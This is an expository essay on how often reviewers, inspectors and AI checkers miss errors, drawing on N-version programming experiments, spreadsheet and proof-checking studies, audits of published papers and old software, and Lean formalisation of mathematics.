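If every error is equally easy to spot, v is zero and the author's reading does not change the detection rate. In the example, v is about 0.15 and the rate falls from 58% to 21%.

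Errors planted in finished work haven't been through the author's own checking, as natural errors have. If the planted errors were like those in a first draft, the colleague would miss 42% of them but 79% of the natural ones, so the trials with errors planted in manuscripts may understate the share of errors that referees miss. Experimenters can avoid this by planting mostly errors that are hard to find, but they have to know how hard the natural ones are to find.

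*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) describes a 1984 study by Allwood of how students correct their own work on mathematical problems. The students sometimes stopped because something seemed wrong or because they suspected a particular mistake. They also rechecked steps they had no reason to doubt, and this often turned up errors they hadn't found when acting on a suspicion. So an author who rereads only the doubtful parts will tend to miss errors in the parts that seemed right.

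Allwood's study doesn't show whether another student would have found more. In the example above, the author's second reading would do as well as the colleague's first, because both have the same chance of spotting each remaining error. An outsider does better only if they notice errors the author tends to miss. That seems likely for slips, since authors may read what they meant to write, but less likely for a misconception that both people hold.

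### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The usual argument for its reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities.

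Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed or if it crashed.

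Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. Most were more reliable than their authors had estimated. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

To get the expected number, write pᵢ for the share of tests that program i failed. The chance that none of the programs fails a test is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇), and the chance that exactly one fails is P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The chance that at least two fail is therefore P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. For n tests and K observed coincidences, Knight and Leveson calculated

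z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

which is how many standard deviations the observed number lies above the expected one. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The actual value was 100.51.

The excess is more striking for larger groups. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, three or more would be expected to fail on the same test less than once in a million tests. This happened 704 times, and on two tests eight programs failed.

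About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the programs used. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of 0° but forgot to check for 180°. Knight and Leveson didn't think that the specification caused these faults. They suggested that some parts of the problem were harder, or that compilers and testing had removed more of the unique faults than the common ones, which is the selection effect.

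### The dispute over independence

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and some former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process and tested the programs too little. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited a UCLA study of six programs in which identical faults were rare.

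In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group had done that test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson added that they had never called the method useless, only warned against relying on calculations that assume independence. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still called the correlation between faults a "debatable topic".

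Better testing would presumably have left fewer faults in the students' programs, as the critics said, but the remaining ones might have been more alike. In the UCLA study, the 82 faults that developers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair, while the 11 found later included another. A single pair is very weak evidence, but the selection effect would produce this pattern.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently (z = 29.2). Taking the majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures.

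Using different AI agent systems didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too big when the points lie almost on a line.

### From authors' failures to checkers' misses

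If independent authors tend to make the same errors, checkers from the same population will probably tend to miss those errors. For example, a programmer who believes that comparing cosines is safe will presumably approve a colleague's program that does so. These experiments can't confirm this, because nobody in them checked anyone else's code. But a checker may notice an omission that they would have made themselves, because reading a finished program leaves more attention for unusual cases than writing one does.

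Counting coincident failures is also a poor way to measure shared misconceptions. The cosine fault was in four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. Knight and Leveson found that apparently unrelated faults could also produce coincident failures, because they affected the same difficult inputs.

The experiment allows a rough estimate of how often a checker would have made the same error as the programmer. Four of the 27 programs had the cosine fault. If one of these four were checked by a different programmer, chosen at random from the other 26, the chance that the checker had made the same mistake would be 3/26, or about 12%. If checkers missed this fault only when they had made it themselves, they would therefore miss it about 12% of the time. The inspectors in most of the code and requirements experiments missed more than half of the faults,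 so shared errors of this kind can't explain most of their misses.

### Building and inspecting spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews experiments on building and inspecting spreadsheets. In 14 studies with 967 people working alone, builders got 3.9% of cells wrong. In nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 people, inspectors found 60% of the errors on average. Panko concludes that people are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them.

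The two percentages have different denominators, though. Suppose a builder gets 39 of a spreadsheet's 1,000 cells wrong. An inspector who finds 60% of these errors misses about 16, and so is wrong about fewer cells than the builder, unless the inspector also flags more than about 23 correct cells as errors. The figures therefore don't show that checking is less accurate than producing.

If errors fell on cells at random, an inspector would have had only about a 4% chance of getting the same cell wrong, yet inspectors missed 40% of the errors. In practice errors must cluster in the difficult cells, so the true chance of a shared error is higher than 4%, but Panko's two averages don't show how much higher.

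Detection rates depend heavily on the type of error. *Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85–99% for slips such as typing the wrong number, 40–60% for wrong formulas, and almost zero for errors in the overall model, such as leaving out something the task required. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) also reports that inspectors in a 1999 experiment found omissions much less often than other errors.

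In one experiment that Panko describes, people built a spreadsheet to calculate the cost of a wall built by crews of two working three eight-hour days. Omissions made up 53% of their errors, and almost all of these left out the number of workers, days or hours. The formulas in such a spreadsheet can all be internally consistent, so an inspector has to go back to the task description to notice the omission, and may misread the same sentence that the spreadsheet's builder did.

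Experiments with planted errors may therefore give misleading averages if they include too few omissions. In another building experiment, 45% of errors were in logic, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. If the rough detection rates apply to these groups, an inspector would miss about 56% of these errors, compared with an average of 40% in the inspection experiments. The 56% is only an illustration because the categories don't match exactly.

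Experience seems to help builders more than inspectors. Panko reports that inexperienced people commonly make about twice as many errors as experienced ones. In an inspection experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors.

### Writing and checking the same proofs

AI models make it easier to compare the two skills, because researchers can give every model the same writing and checking tasks. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* with 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Each model wrote its own proofs and judged 91 AI-written proofs of the same problems, which human experts had already marked valid or invalid. An automatic checker trained on expert judgments scored the models' own proofs. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a model also had to give reasons that matched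 the experts' analysis.

The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Own proofs valid | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Overall checking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 62 | 53 | 64 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 60 | 53 | 60 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 96 | 47 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 68 | 63 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 99 | 41 | 58 |
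| GLM-5.2 | 36 | 82 | 58 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34 | 80 | 50 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 30 | 92 | 44 | 60 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 22 | 96 | 34 | 50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 | 96 | 32 | 49 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates before it, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either rate is low, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

Kong and colleagues compared models' writing and checking skills using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models come in the same order on both skills, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Writing ability correlated at 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs but only 0.21 with the overall checking score, because better writers also tended to accept fewer of the valid proofs (−0.49), which cancelled much of their advantage.

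Models that write better proofs may recognise more errors, or they may just be stricter. On the full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 95 valid ones, and in 94 of those cases it treated something like a conventional omission as a real error. A model got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if its reasons were right, but a model that objects to more things is more likely to mention the fatal error.

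Eleven entries are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. If they were a random sample of models, the usual 95% range would be roughly −0.4 to 0.7 for the overall score and 0.35 to 0.94 for rejecting invalid proofs. They aren't, since GPT-5.5 appears twice and four entries come from OpenAI. Without the two weakest writers, the correlation with the overall score changes from 0.21 to −0.44, while the correlation with rejecting invalid proofs falls only to 0.60. So there is decent evidence that better writers reject more invalid proofs, but the 0.21 correlation with the overall score is compatible with almost any modest relationship.

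Some models could check proofs that they couldn't write. gpt-oss-120b wrote valid proofs only 6% of the time, but it accepted nearly all the valid proofs it checked and correctly explained what was wrong with 32% of the invalid ones. The best writer had no such advantage as a checker. It wrote valid proofs 62% of the time, and it correctly judged 53% of valid proofs and 64% of invalid ones. These rates apply to fairly difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues had filtered out proofs that another model could judge easily.

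GPT-5.5 also missed structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, which it seldom made itself. Only two of its 94 failed proofs on the full set of 245 problems had structural errors. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted as a checker, 25 had structural errors and 74 had errors of reasoning. These counts aren't miss rates, which also depend on how many errors of each kind the proofs contained. But they are further evidence that checkers miss errors for reasons other than being prone to make them. Writing a complete argument and noticing that someone else's is incomplete seem to be partly separate skills.

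### When the answer key is wrong

All of these comparisons need somebody to decide which answers are right, and that person can make errors too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations that physicists supplied with solutions. Many of the physicists had adapted the problems from their own recent papers, so they were unusually well placed to get the solutions right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra eventually got 49 of the 50 answers right.

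Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of the model's answers as wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with the model's. The experts had overlooked errors in their own calculations until a different answer gave them a reason to look again. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate the experts' error rate from it.

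If an expert and the model had made the same error, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had that reason. This could have happened, particularly as some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. Knight and Leveson acknowledged the same limitation in 1986, because a fault common to all 27 programs and the trusted 28th would never have shown up as a failure.

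## Later audits of published papers and released software

Auditors look for errors in work that has already passed review, such as published papers or released software. These errors occurred naturally, so an experimenter can't have made them too easy to spot. But auditors only count errors that got through review. To work out a miss rate, you also need to know how many errors the reviewers caught.

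Suppose referees caught C errors in a paper and an auditor later finds A more. The auditor may have overlooked some too, so the referees' miss rate is at least

A / (A + C).

If an auditor finds four errors and the referees had already caught one, the referees missed at least 80% of the errors. If they had caught 36, they missed at least 10%. An auditor who doesn't know how many errors the referees caught can't tell these two cases apart. Audits of approved work also leave out the errors that led referees to reject other papers, which can make referees look worse than they are.

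### Trial reports before and after review

The BMC series of medical journals publishes every submitted version of a paper along with the reviewers' comments, so researchers can estimate both numbers. Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, used these records to study 93 trial reports from 2012. They noted which details required by the CONSORT guideline were missing from the first version and whether the authors had added them by the final one.

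| Missing detail | Added during review | Never added | Share of gaps that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 22 | 21 | 49% |
| How the researchers produced the random order | 11 | 35 | 76% |
| How they chose the number of patients | 9 | 32 | 78% |
| Who knew which treatment patients got | 11 | 46 | 81% |
| How they kept the next assignment hidden | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| Harms | 2 | 60 | 97% |

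Of the 203 gaps in the four details about randomisation, blinding and sample size, 163 (80%) remained, the same as the usual reviewers' miss rate in the COBPeer study. The figure for harms may be too high, because some trials tested counselling or lifestyle changes and may have had no harms to report.

The share of gaps that remained isn't quite a miss rate, because a reviewer can point out a gap that the author then doesn't fix. Hopewell and colleagues found six reports in which a reviewer asked about a missing sample size calculation and the author either didn't respond or admitted there wasn't one. Counting those six as caught lowers the figure for sample size from 78% to 63%. But reviewers didn't prompt every correction. They mentioned trial registration in only 11 reports, yet 22 authors added it, so at least half of those authors had some other reason, perhaps a request from an editor.

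Reviewers also introduced problems, which miss rates don't measure. They asked for extra analyses in 20 reports, and in 15 of these the authors added unplanned analyses without telling readers they were unplanned. Readers could then mistake a chance pattern for the result of a planned analysis.

Hopewell's team needed only 15 to 20 minutes per report to go through the checklist. They suggested that a trained editorial assistant could do it before the paper went to referees.

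### An AI audit of machine-learning papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to audit 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. The model first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and numbers that contradicted each other. A second pass then removed objections that seemed mistaken. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The number per paper rose at all three venues:

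| Venue | Flagged mistakes per paper, earliest year | Latest year | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 (2025) | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 (2025) | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 (2025) | 36.0% |

The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. Some false alarms came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one case, the conversion software dropped a square root from a correct formula.

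They judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The AI checker had called 76 of the 263 substantive, including 62 of those 86. In one of the worst cases, a single invalid step undermined three of a paper's four main theoretical results. Most of the mistakes were minor. For example, one paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

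The researchers drew the 60 papers from the about 27% of the 2,500 in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. The average published paper therefore probably contains fewer than the 1.4 substantive mistakes per paper in this sample.

The average paper probably contains more than 4.66 mistakes, even allowing for false alarms. The checker found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers planted in some of their own papers. If it finds the same share of natural mistakes, and 83% of its flags are right, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.6). The figure would be higher still if natural mistakes were harder to find than planted ones.

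Longer papers could explain some of the rise over time, especially as NeurIPS recently began requiring authors to put appendices in the same file, but the number also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. Refereeing didn't necessarily get worse, because authors may have made more mistakes, or fitted more mathematics into ten pages, while referees kept catching the same share. The audit didn't count what referees had caught, so it doesn't show what share of mistakes they missed.

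### Errors that authors find before submission

Google gave authors an AI checker, the Paper Assistant Tool, to use on their manuscripts shortly before the deadlines for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and ICML, a machine learning conference. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.6% of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey said the tool had found errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. Among 733 ICML respondents, the figure was 35.4%. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages.

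No referee had seen these papers yet, so the figures show how often authors make serious errors and fail to notice them. The figures can't be combined with Bianchi's to estimate how many errors get past referees, because the conferences, tools and definitions of a serious error all differed.

The survey may also exaggerate how common such errors are. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so fewer than one in five led to a response, and authors may have been more likely to respond if the tool had found such an error in their paper. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the ICML figure is higher because its papers are less mathematically rigorous, but the two groups also used different versions of the tool.

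The same researchers tested the tool on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with errors that had led to corrections or retractions. It found 26 of the 29 known errors, while a single query to the model Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16. The tool splits a paper into sections and uses more computing time on the harder ones. The test didn't measure false alarms, and it included only errors that people had already found.

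### Fabricated citations

Referees miss some errors that are very easy to check. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, searched 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 for references to work that doesn't exist. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 confirmed cases, apparently made up by AI models, in 51 papers (GPTZero also gives this figure as 53).

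In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions, while most of the others mixed real and false details. Two references in the same paper gave the author's name as "Firstname Lastname".

Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for its title. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers to flag invented citations (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026). Ansari concludes that checking citations is not part of a reviewer's normal work.

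That is probably right. A program can look up every reference in a paper. If there are 50 and each takes a reviewer a minute, checking them all would take 50 minutes of the three hours that Leike allows for a review. If two of the 50 were invented and the reviewer looked up only five at random, they would find at least one of the two 19% of the time.

The board pointed out that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have asked an AI model to format a reference to a real source and got false details back. So reviewers may have been sensible to spend their time on other things, but then editors and readers can't assume that anybody has checked the references.

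The 100 citations don't give a miss rate either, because nobody knows how many others the reviewers caught. Authors also usually revise conference papers after acceptance, so some of the invented references may have been added after review.

### Missed or never read

A reviewer may miss an error because they read the passage closely and saw nothing wrong, or because they never read it closely. If r is the chance that a reviewer reads the faulty passage closely, and d is the chance that they then notice the error, the detection rate is r × d. A miss rate of 80% could mean that reviewers read everything closely and notice one error in five, or that they read only a fifth of the work closely and notice every error in it.

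The remedy depends on why reviewers miss an error. If they leave passages unread, an editor can give them more time or divide the work among more people. If they read the passage but don't notice the error, a second reading by someone with the same training may not help, particularly if that person would be likely to make the same error.

A reviewer who read "Firstname Lastname" is unlikely to have thought it was a real author. The gaps in the trial reports are harder to classify because there was no faulty passage to read. A reviewer could read every word of a report without wondering how the researchers had kept the next assignment hidden.

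Economic theory provides some evidence that referees skip proofs. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) examines four published papers with flawed results. One is a 1985 paper by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole that has been cited more than 2,000 times. In 2026, *Econometrica* published a counterexample to one of Tirole's claims in that paper.

Another of the papers, from 1992, wrongly assumed in its proof that a sequence of numbers that doesn't converge must keep making jumps larger than some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample, because it swings between −1 and 1 forever but its steps get closer and closer to zero. The paper's conclusion was still true, and a correction in 2023 gave a valid proof. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a project to formalise papers in economics and computation, also reports true theorems with incorrect proofs. Seven of the 50 papers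 in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

Toda chose the four economics papers because he had helped find or correct their errors, so they don't show how common such errors are. The evidence about whether reviewers read proofs comes mainly from one of the four, which Toda co-wrote. Ten reviewers and advisers at four journals assessed it, and it seemed to Toda that none of them had read the proofs. Three of the journals rejected the paper. The fourth accepted it without changes after a single report, and the authors had to publish a correction the following year.

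A referee who read a proof and found nothing wrong might not mention it, so some of the ten may have read more than Toda thinks and missed the error. Still, Toda's impression that few referees in economic theory read proofs fits with reports from other fields. Jayaram and colleagues say that proofs submitted to STOC are rarely checked in full, and Greiffenhagen found that mathematics referees often don't check proofs line by line.

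Toda also asked several AI models to check the papers. For the faulty claim in Tirole's paper, every model's first answer was that the claim was correct or essentially correct. This is a clearer case of reading an error and missing it, because the models had the whole paper and Toda had told them which proof to check. On the first request, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did find problems in the 1992 proof and in Toda's own paper, but corrections to both had already appeared and may have been in its training data.

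### Old faults in widely used software

In 2026, AI systems found serious faults that had been in some of the most important open-source projects for decades, even though anyone can read the code and many experts had studied it.

Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads). An attacker could run their own code on a server by sending it a malformed network message as it started up. The faulty code dated from April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had since revised the code four times and security auditors had reviewed it. Several projects had also fuzzed it, running it automatically on large numbers of unusual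 inputs to see whether it failed.

In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced twelve security faults. AISLE, a company that uses AI to search for such faults, says it found all twelve and that three dated from 1998–2000. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* confirms the company's role in at least one of them, crediting two AISLE researchers and a person from another firm. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's statement that teams including Google's had audited the code for more than two decades.

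Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The fault let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video.

The EDK II flaw is the best documented case of experts reading a fault and missing it, since they had worked on the faulty code itself. But a maintainer who revises code for another purpose may not be looking for security holes. The evidence for OpenSSL is weaker, because audits of a large library don't show that anyone closely read the faulty lines. AISLE had found another OpenSSL fault in 2025, about 15 years old, and thinks it escaped notice because it was in a part of the library that programs rarely use. Reviewers may have had little reason to read that code, and users would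 seldom have triggered the fault.

Some faults would survive for decades even if reviewers read everything. If four independent reviews each miss 43% of a program's faults, as the average software inspection does, a given fault has a 3.4% chance of surviving all four (0.43⁴). A program that began with 1,000 faults would still have about 34, and reports of those 34 would not show that reviewers had caught the other 966. More would survive if the same faults were hard for every reviewer to find.

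Faisal reports that Google's AI found the EDK II flaw independently of Anthropic's. This suggests the flaw wasn't exceptionally hard for current AI systems to find, even though people had overlooked it for 18 years. But the systems' miss rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many other flaws they overlooked in the same code.

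## Computer checking of mathematics that experts had approved

People who audit published papers or old code can overlook errors too, so their audits give only a lower limit on how many errors the first checkers missed. Mathematicians can do a stricter audit by rewriting a theorem and its proof for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Nearly all the approved theorems checked this way have turned out to be true, but quite a few had mistakes in their wording or their proofs.

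### How a proof assistant works

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that mathematicians have adopted Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, more widely than any other proof assistant.

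To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you supply three things:

1. **A definition.** A whole number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k.
2. **A formal statement.** For all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.
3. **A proof.** Take a and b such that m = a + a and n = b + b. Then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), so a + b is the number that the definition asks for.

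People write the proof in a kind of shorthand, which Lean expands into elementary steps. The equation in the proof, for example, needs several uses of the rules for reordering and regrouping a sum. A small program called the kernel then checks each elementary step. Bugs in the much larger program that expands the shorthand don't lead Lean to accept an invalid proof, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

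A proof that the kernel accepts certifies the formal statement. Readers who trust the kernel can skip the proof, however long, but still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. Suppose you carelessly defined n as even if n = k + k for some *real* number k. Every whole number would then be even, the proof would still work, and the kernel would accept a theorem that isn't about even numbers. This is a misformalisation, a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem.

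Most definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that Lean's users write and review. A wrong definition there would affect every theorem that relied on it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalising mathematics on a large scale, but says that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Formalising a proof can also show its author where it is incomplete. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes submitting a sixty-page paper which claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer thought a subtle mistake was likely, didn't look for it, and advised Fukui to formalise the argument. Fukui formalised large parts of it in Lean but got stuck at one step. The manuscript relied on certain polynomials not being squares, but it needed them never to take square values.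 For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, a square number. To continue, Fukui had to write down the missing claim as an assumption, and then saw that nothing in the manuscript proved it.

### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* describes AnnalsChallenge, a project based mainly at Imperial College London. Over ten months, specialists wrote formal statements of the main results of 50 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. They left the proofs to others. They then reviewed every statement by hand for missing assumptions, mishandled special cases and misreadings of the paper.

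After that, they ran three AI audits on each file, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and examined the findings themselves:

| What the AI audits found | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| The paper lacked an assumption, and its theorem was false without it | 7 |
| The specialists had made a mistake in the formal statement | 11 |

Nearly all the missing assumptions were trivial. One theorem, by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao, requires a certain set to be nonempty, a condition missing from the paper. Another, by Bhargava, is about polynomials of degree n and is false when n = 2.

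A theorem by Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park shows how this happens. Suppose you pick each item in a finite collection with probability p, and you want your selection to have some property that adding more items can't destroy. The threshold is the value of p at which you succeed half the time. The theorem gives an upper limit for it:

threshold ≤ K × q × log ℓ.

Here K is a constant, q is another quantity that depends on the property, and ℓ is the number of items in the largest selection that has the property but would lose it if you removed any item.

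If the property is "includes item A", the only minimal selection with that property is A by itself, so ℓ = 1. You pick A with probability p, so the threshold is 1/2. But log 1 = 0, so the theorem would imply that 1/2 ≤ 0. Requiring ℓ to be at least 2 fixes this. The theorem is useful for complicated properties with large ℓ, which may be why nobody had corrected the error.

Referees may not have missed the slips in all seven papers. A referee who noticed that a set had to be non-empty might have thought it too obvious to mention, just as mathematicians judging short proofs disagree about which gaps matter. But the AnnalsChallenge specialists were looking for missing assumptions. The paper's appendix lists slips in nine of the published papers, and the specialists' own review missed the slips in seven of those nine (78%). The BMJ's reviewers had about the same miss rate, although nine papers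 are too few to give a reliable one.

The specialists' own mistakes are more worrying for anyone who relies on formal proofs. People who knew both the mathematics and Lean wrote and reviewed these statements, and 22% were still wrong. These were also the easier cases. The specialists had rated all 207 papers from the period on how hard their main theorems would be to state formally. They took 47 of the 50 from the two easiest of five levels and none from the two hardest. Nobody has found another misformalisation since the specialists released the statements.

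Formal Conjectures, another collection, has also needed many corrections. It contains 3,604 formalised statements, mostly open problems, and by 2 October 2026 its maintainers had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations, or about 14 for every 100 statements. This isn't quite an error rate, because one statement may need several corrections and some mistakes may not have been found.

Trying to prove a statement exposes some of these mistakes. Nobody can prove a statement that a mistake has made false, and somebody may well disprove it, but a mistake that makes a statement too weak just makes the proof easier. By the same date, people using AI systems had submitted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems, so those 40 are true as now stated. The other ten still had no formal proof.

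A formal statement can also be correct but differ from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains how to interpret such code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

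### Proofs too long or too trusted to check

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui reports that after years of work, the *Annals* referees said they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005. Hales had begun a project in 2003 to formalise the whole proof, and it was finished in August 2014.

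The referees were right to believe the theorem, but one success can't show whether 99% was the right level of certainty. The same result would have been unsurprising if they had been only 80% certain.

Years after publication, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong, and that a well-known paper he had published in 1991 claimed something false. Fukui explains that nobody checks the hard technical arguments of a trusted author in detail, and some of the referees Greiffenhagen interviewed admitted to something similar. These errors were found without a proof assistant, but they convinced Voevodsky that only computers could guarantee correctness on a large scale, and he spent his last years working on foundations for computer-checked mathematics.

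The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its proof is too long for any one referee to check, with parts published by about a hundred mathematicians in hundreds of articles. The proof was announced as complete in 1983, but one case was still open. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled that case in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

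*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* notes that nobody had formalised this proof by the start of October 2026. On 26 October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole classification. Dozens of AI agents had written it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the human proof at about 15,000 pages and reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

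Some errors were almost certain in 15,000 pages. If each page had only a one in a thousand chance of containing an error that referees had missed, there would be 15 such errors on average, and the chance of having none would be about e⁻¹⁵, or three in ten million. But Axiom Math's computer-checked version shows that the theorem is true, so the errors can't have been fatal in the way that the simple model of long works assumes.

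### Why most of the theorems survived

In September 2026 one of Anthropic's models completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it was the last of the 100 theorems on Freek Wiedijk's list of challenges for proof assistants to be formally proved. The list was about twenty years old, so nobody could quietly leave out theorems that turned out to be false. If each theorem had had a 3% chance of being false, all 100 would have turned out to be true only about 5% of the time, as they did.

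Mathematicians had used and re-proved many of the theorems for generations before computers checked them, so these theorems are a poor guide to the average new paper, which few people may ever read closely. People also tend to formalise results that they already believe, and a formalisation that gets stuck attracts less attention than one that succeeds.

A theorem can also be true when its proof is wrong, like the 1992 economics theorem whose proof Toda helped to correct. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a result before they can prove it, because they have tried examples or because it fits with other results they trust. A theorem being true is therefore only weak evidence that its referees caught the errors in its proof.

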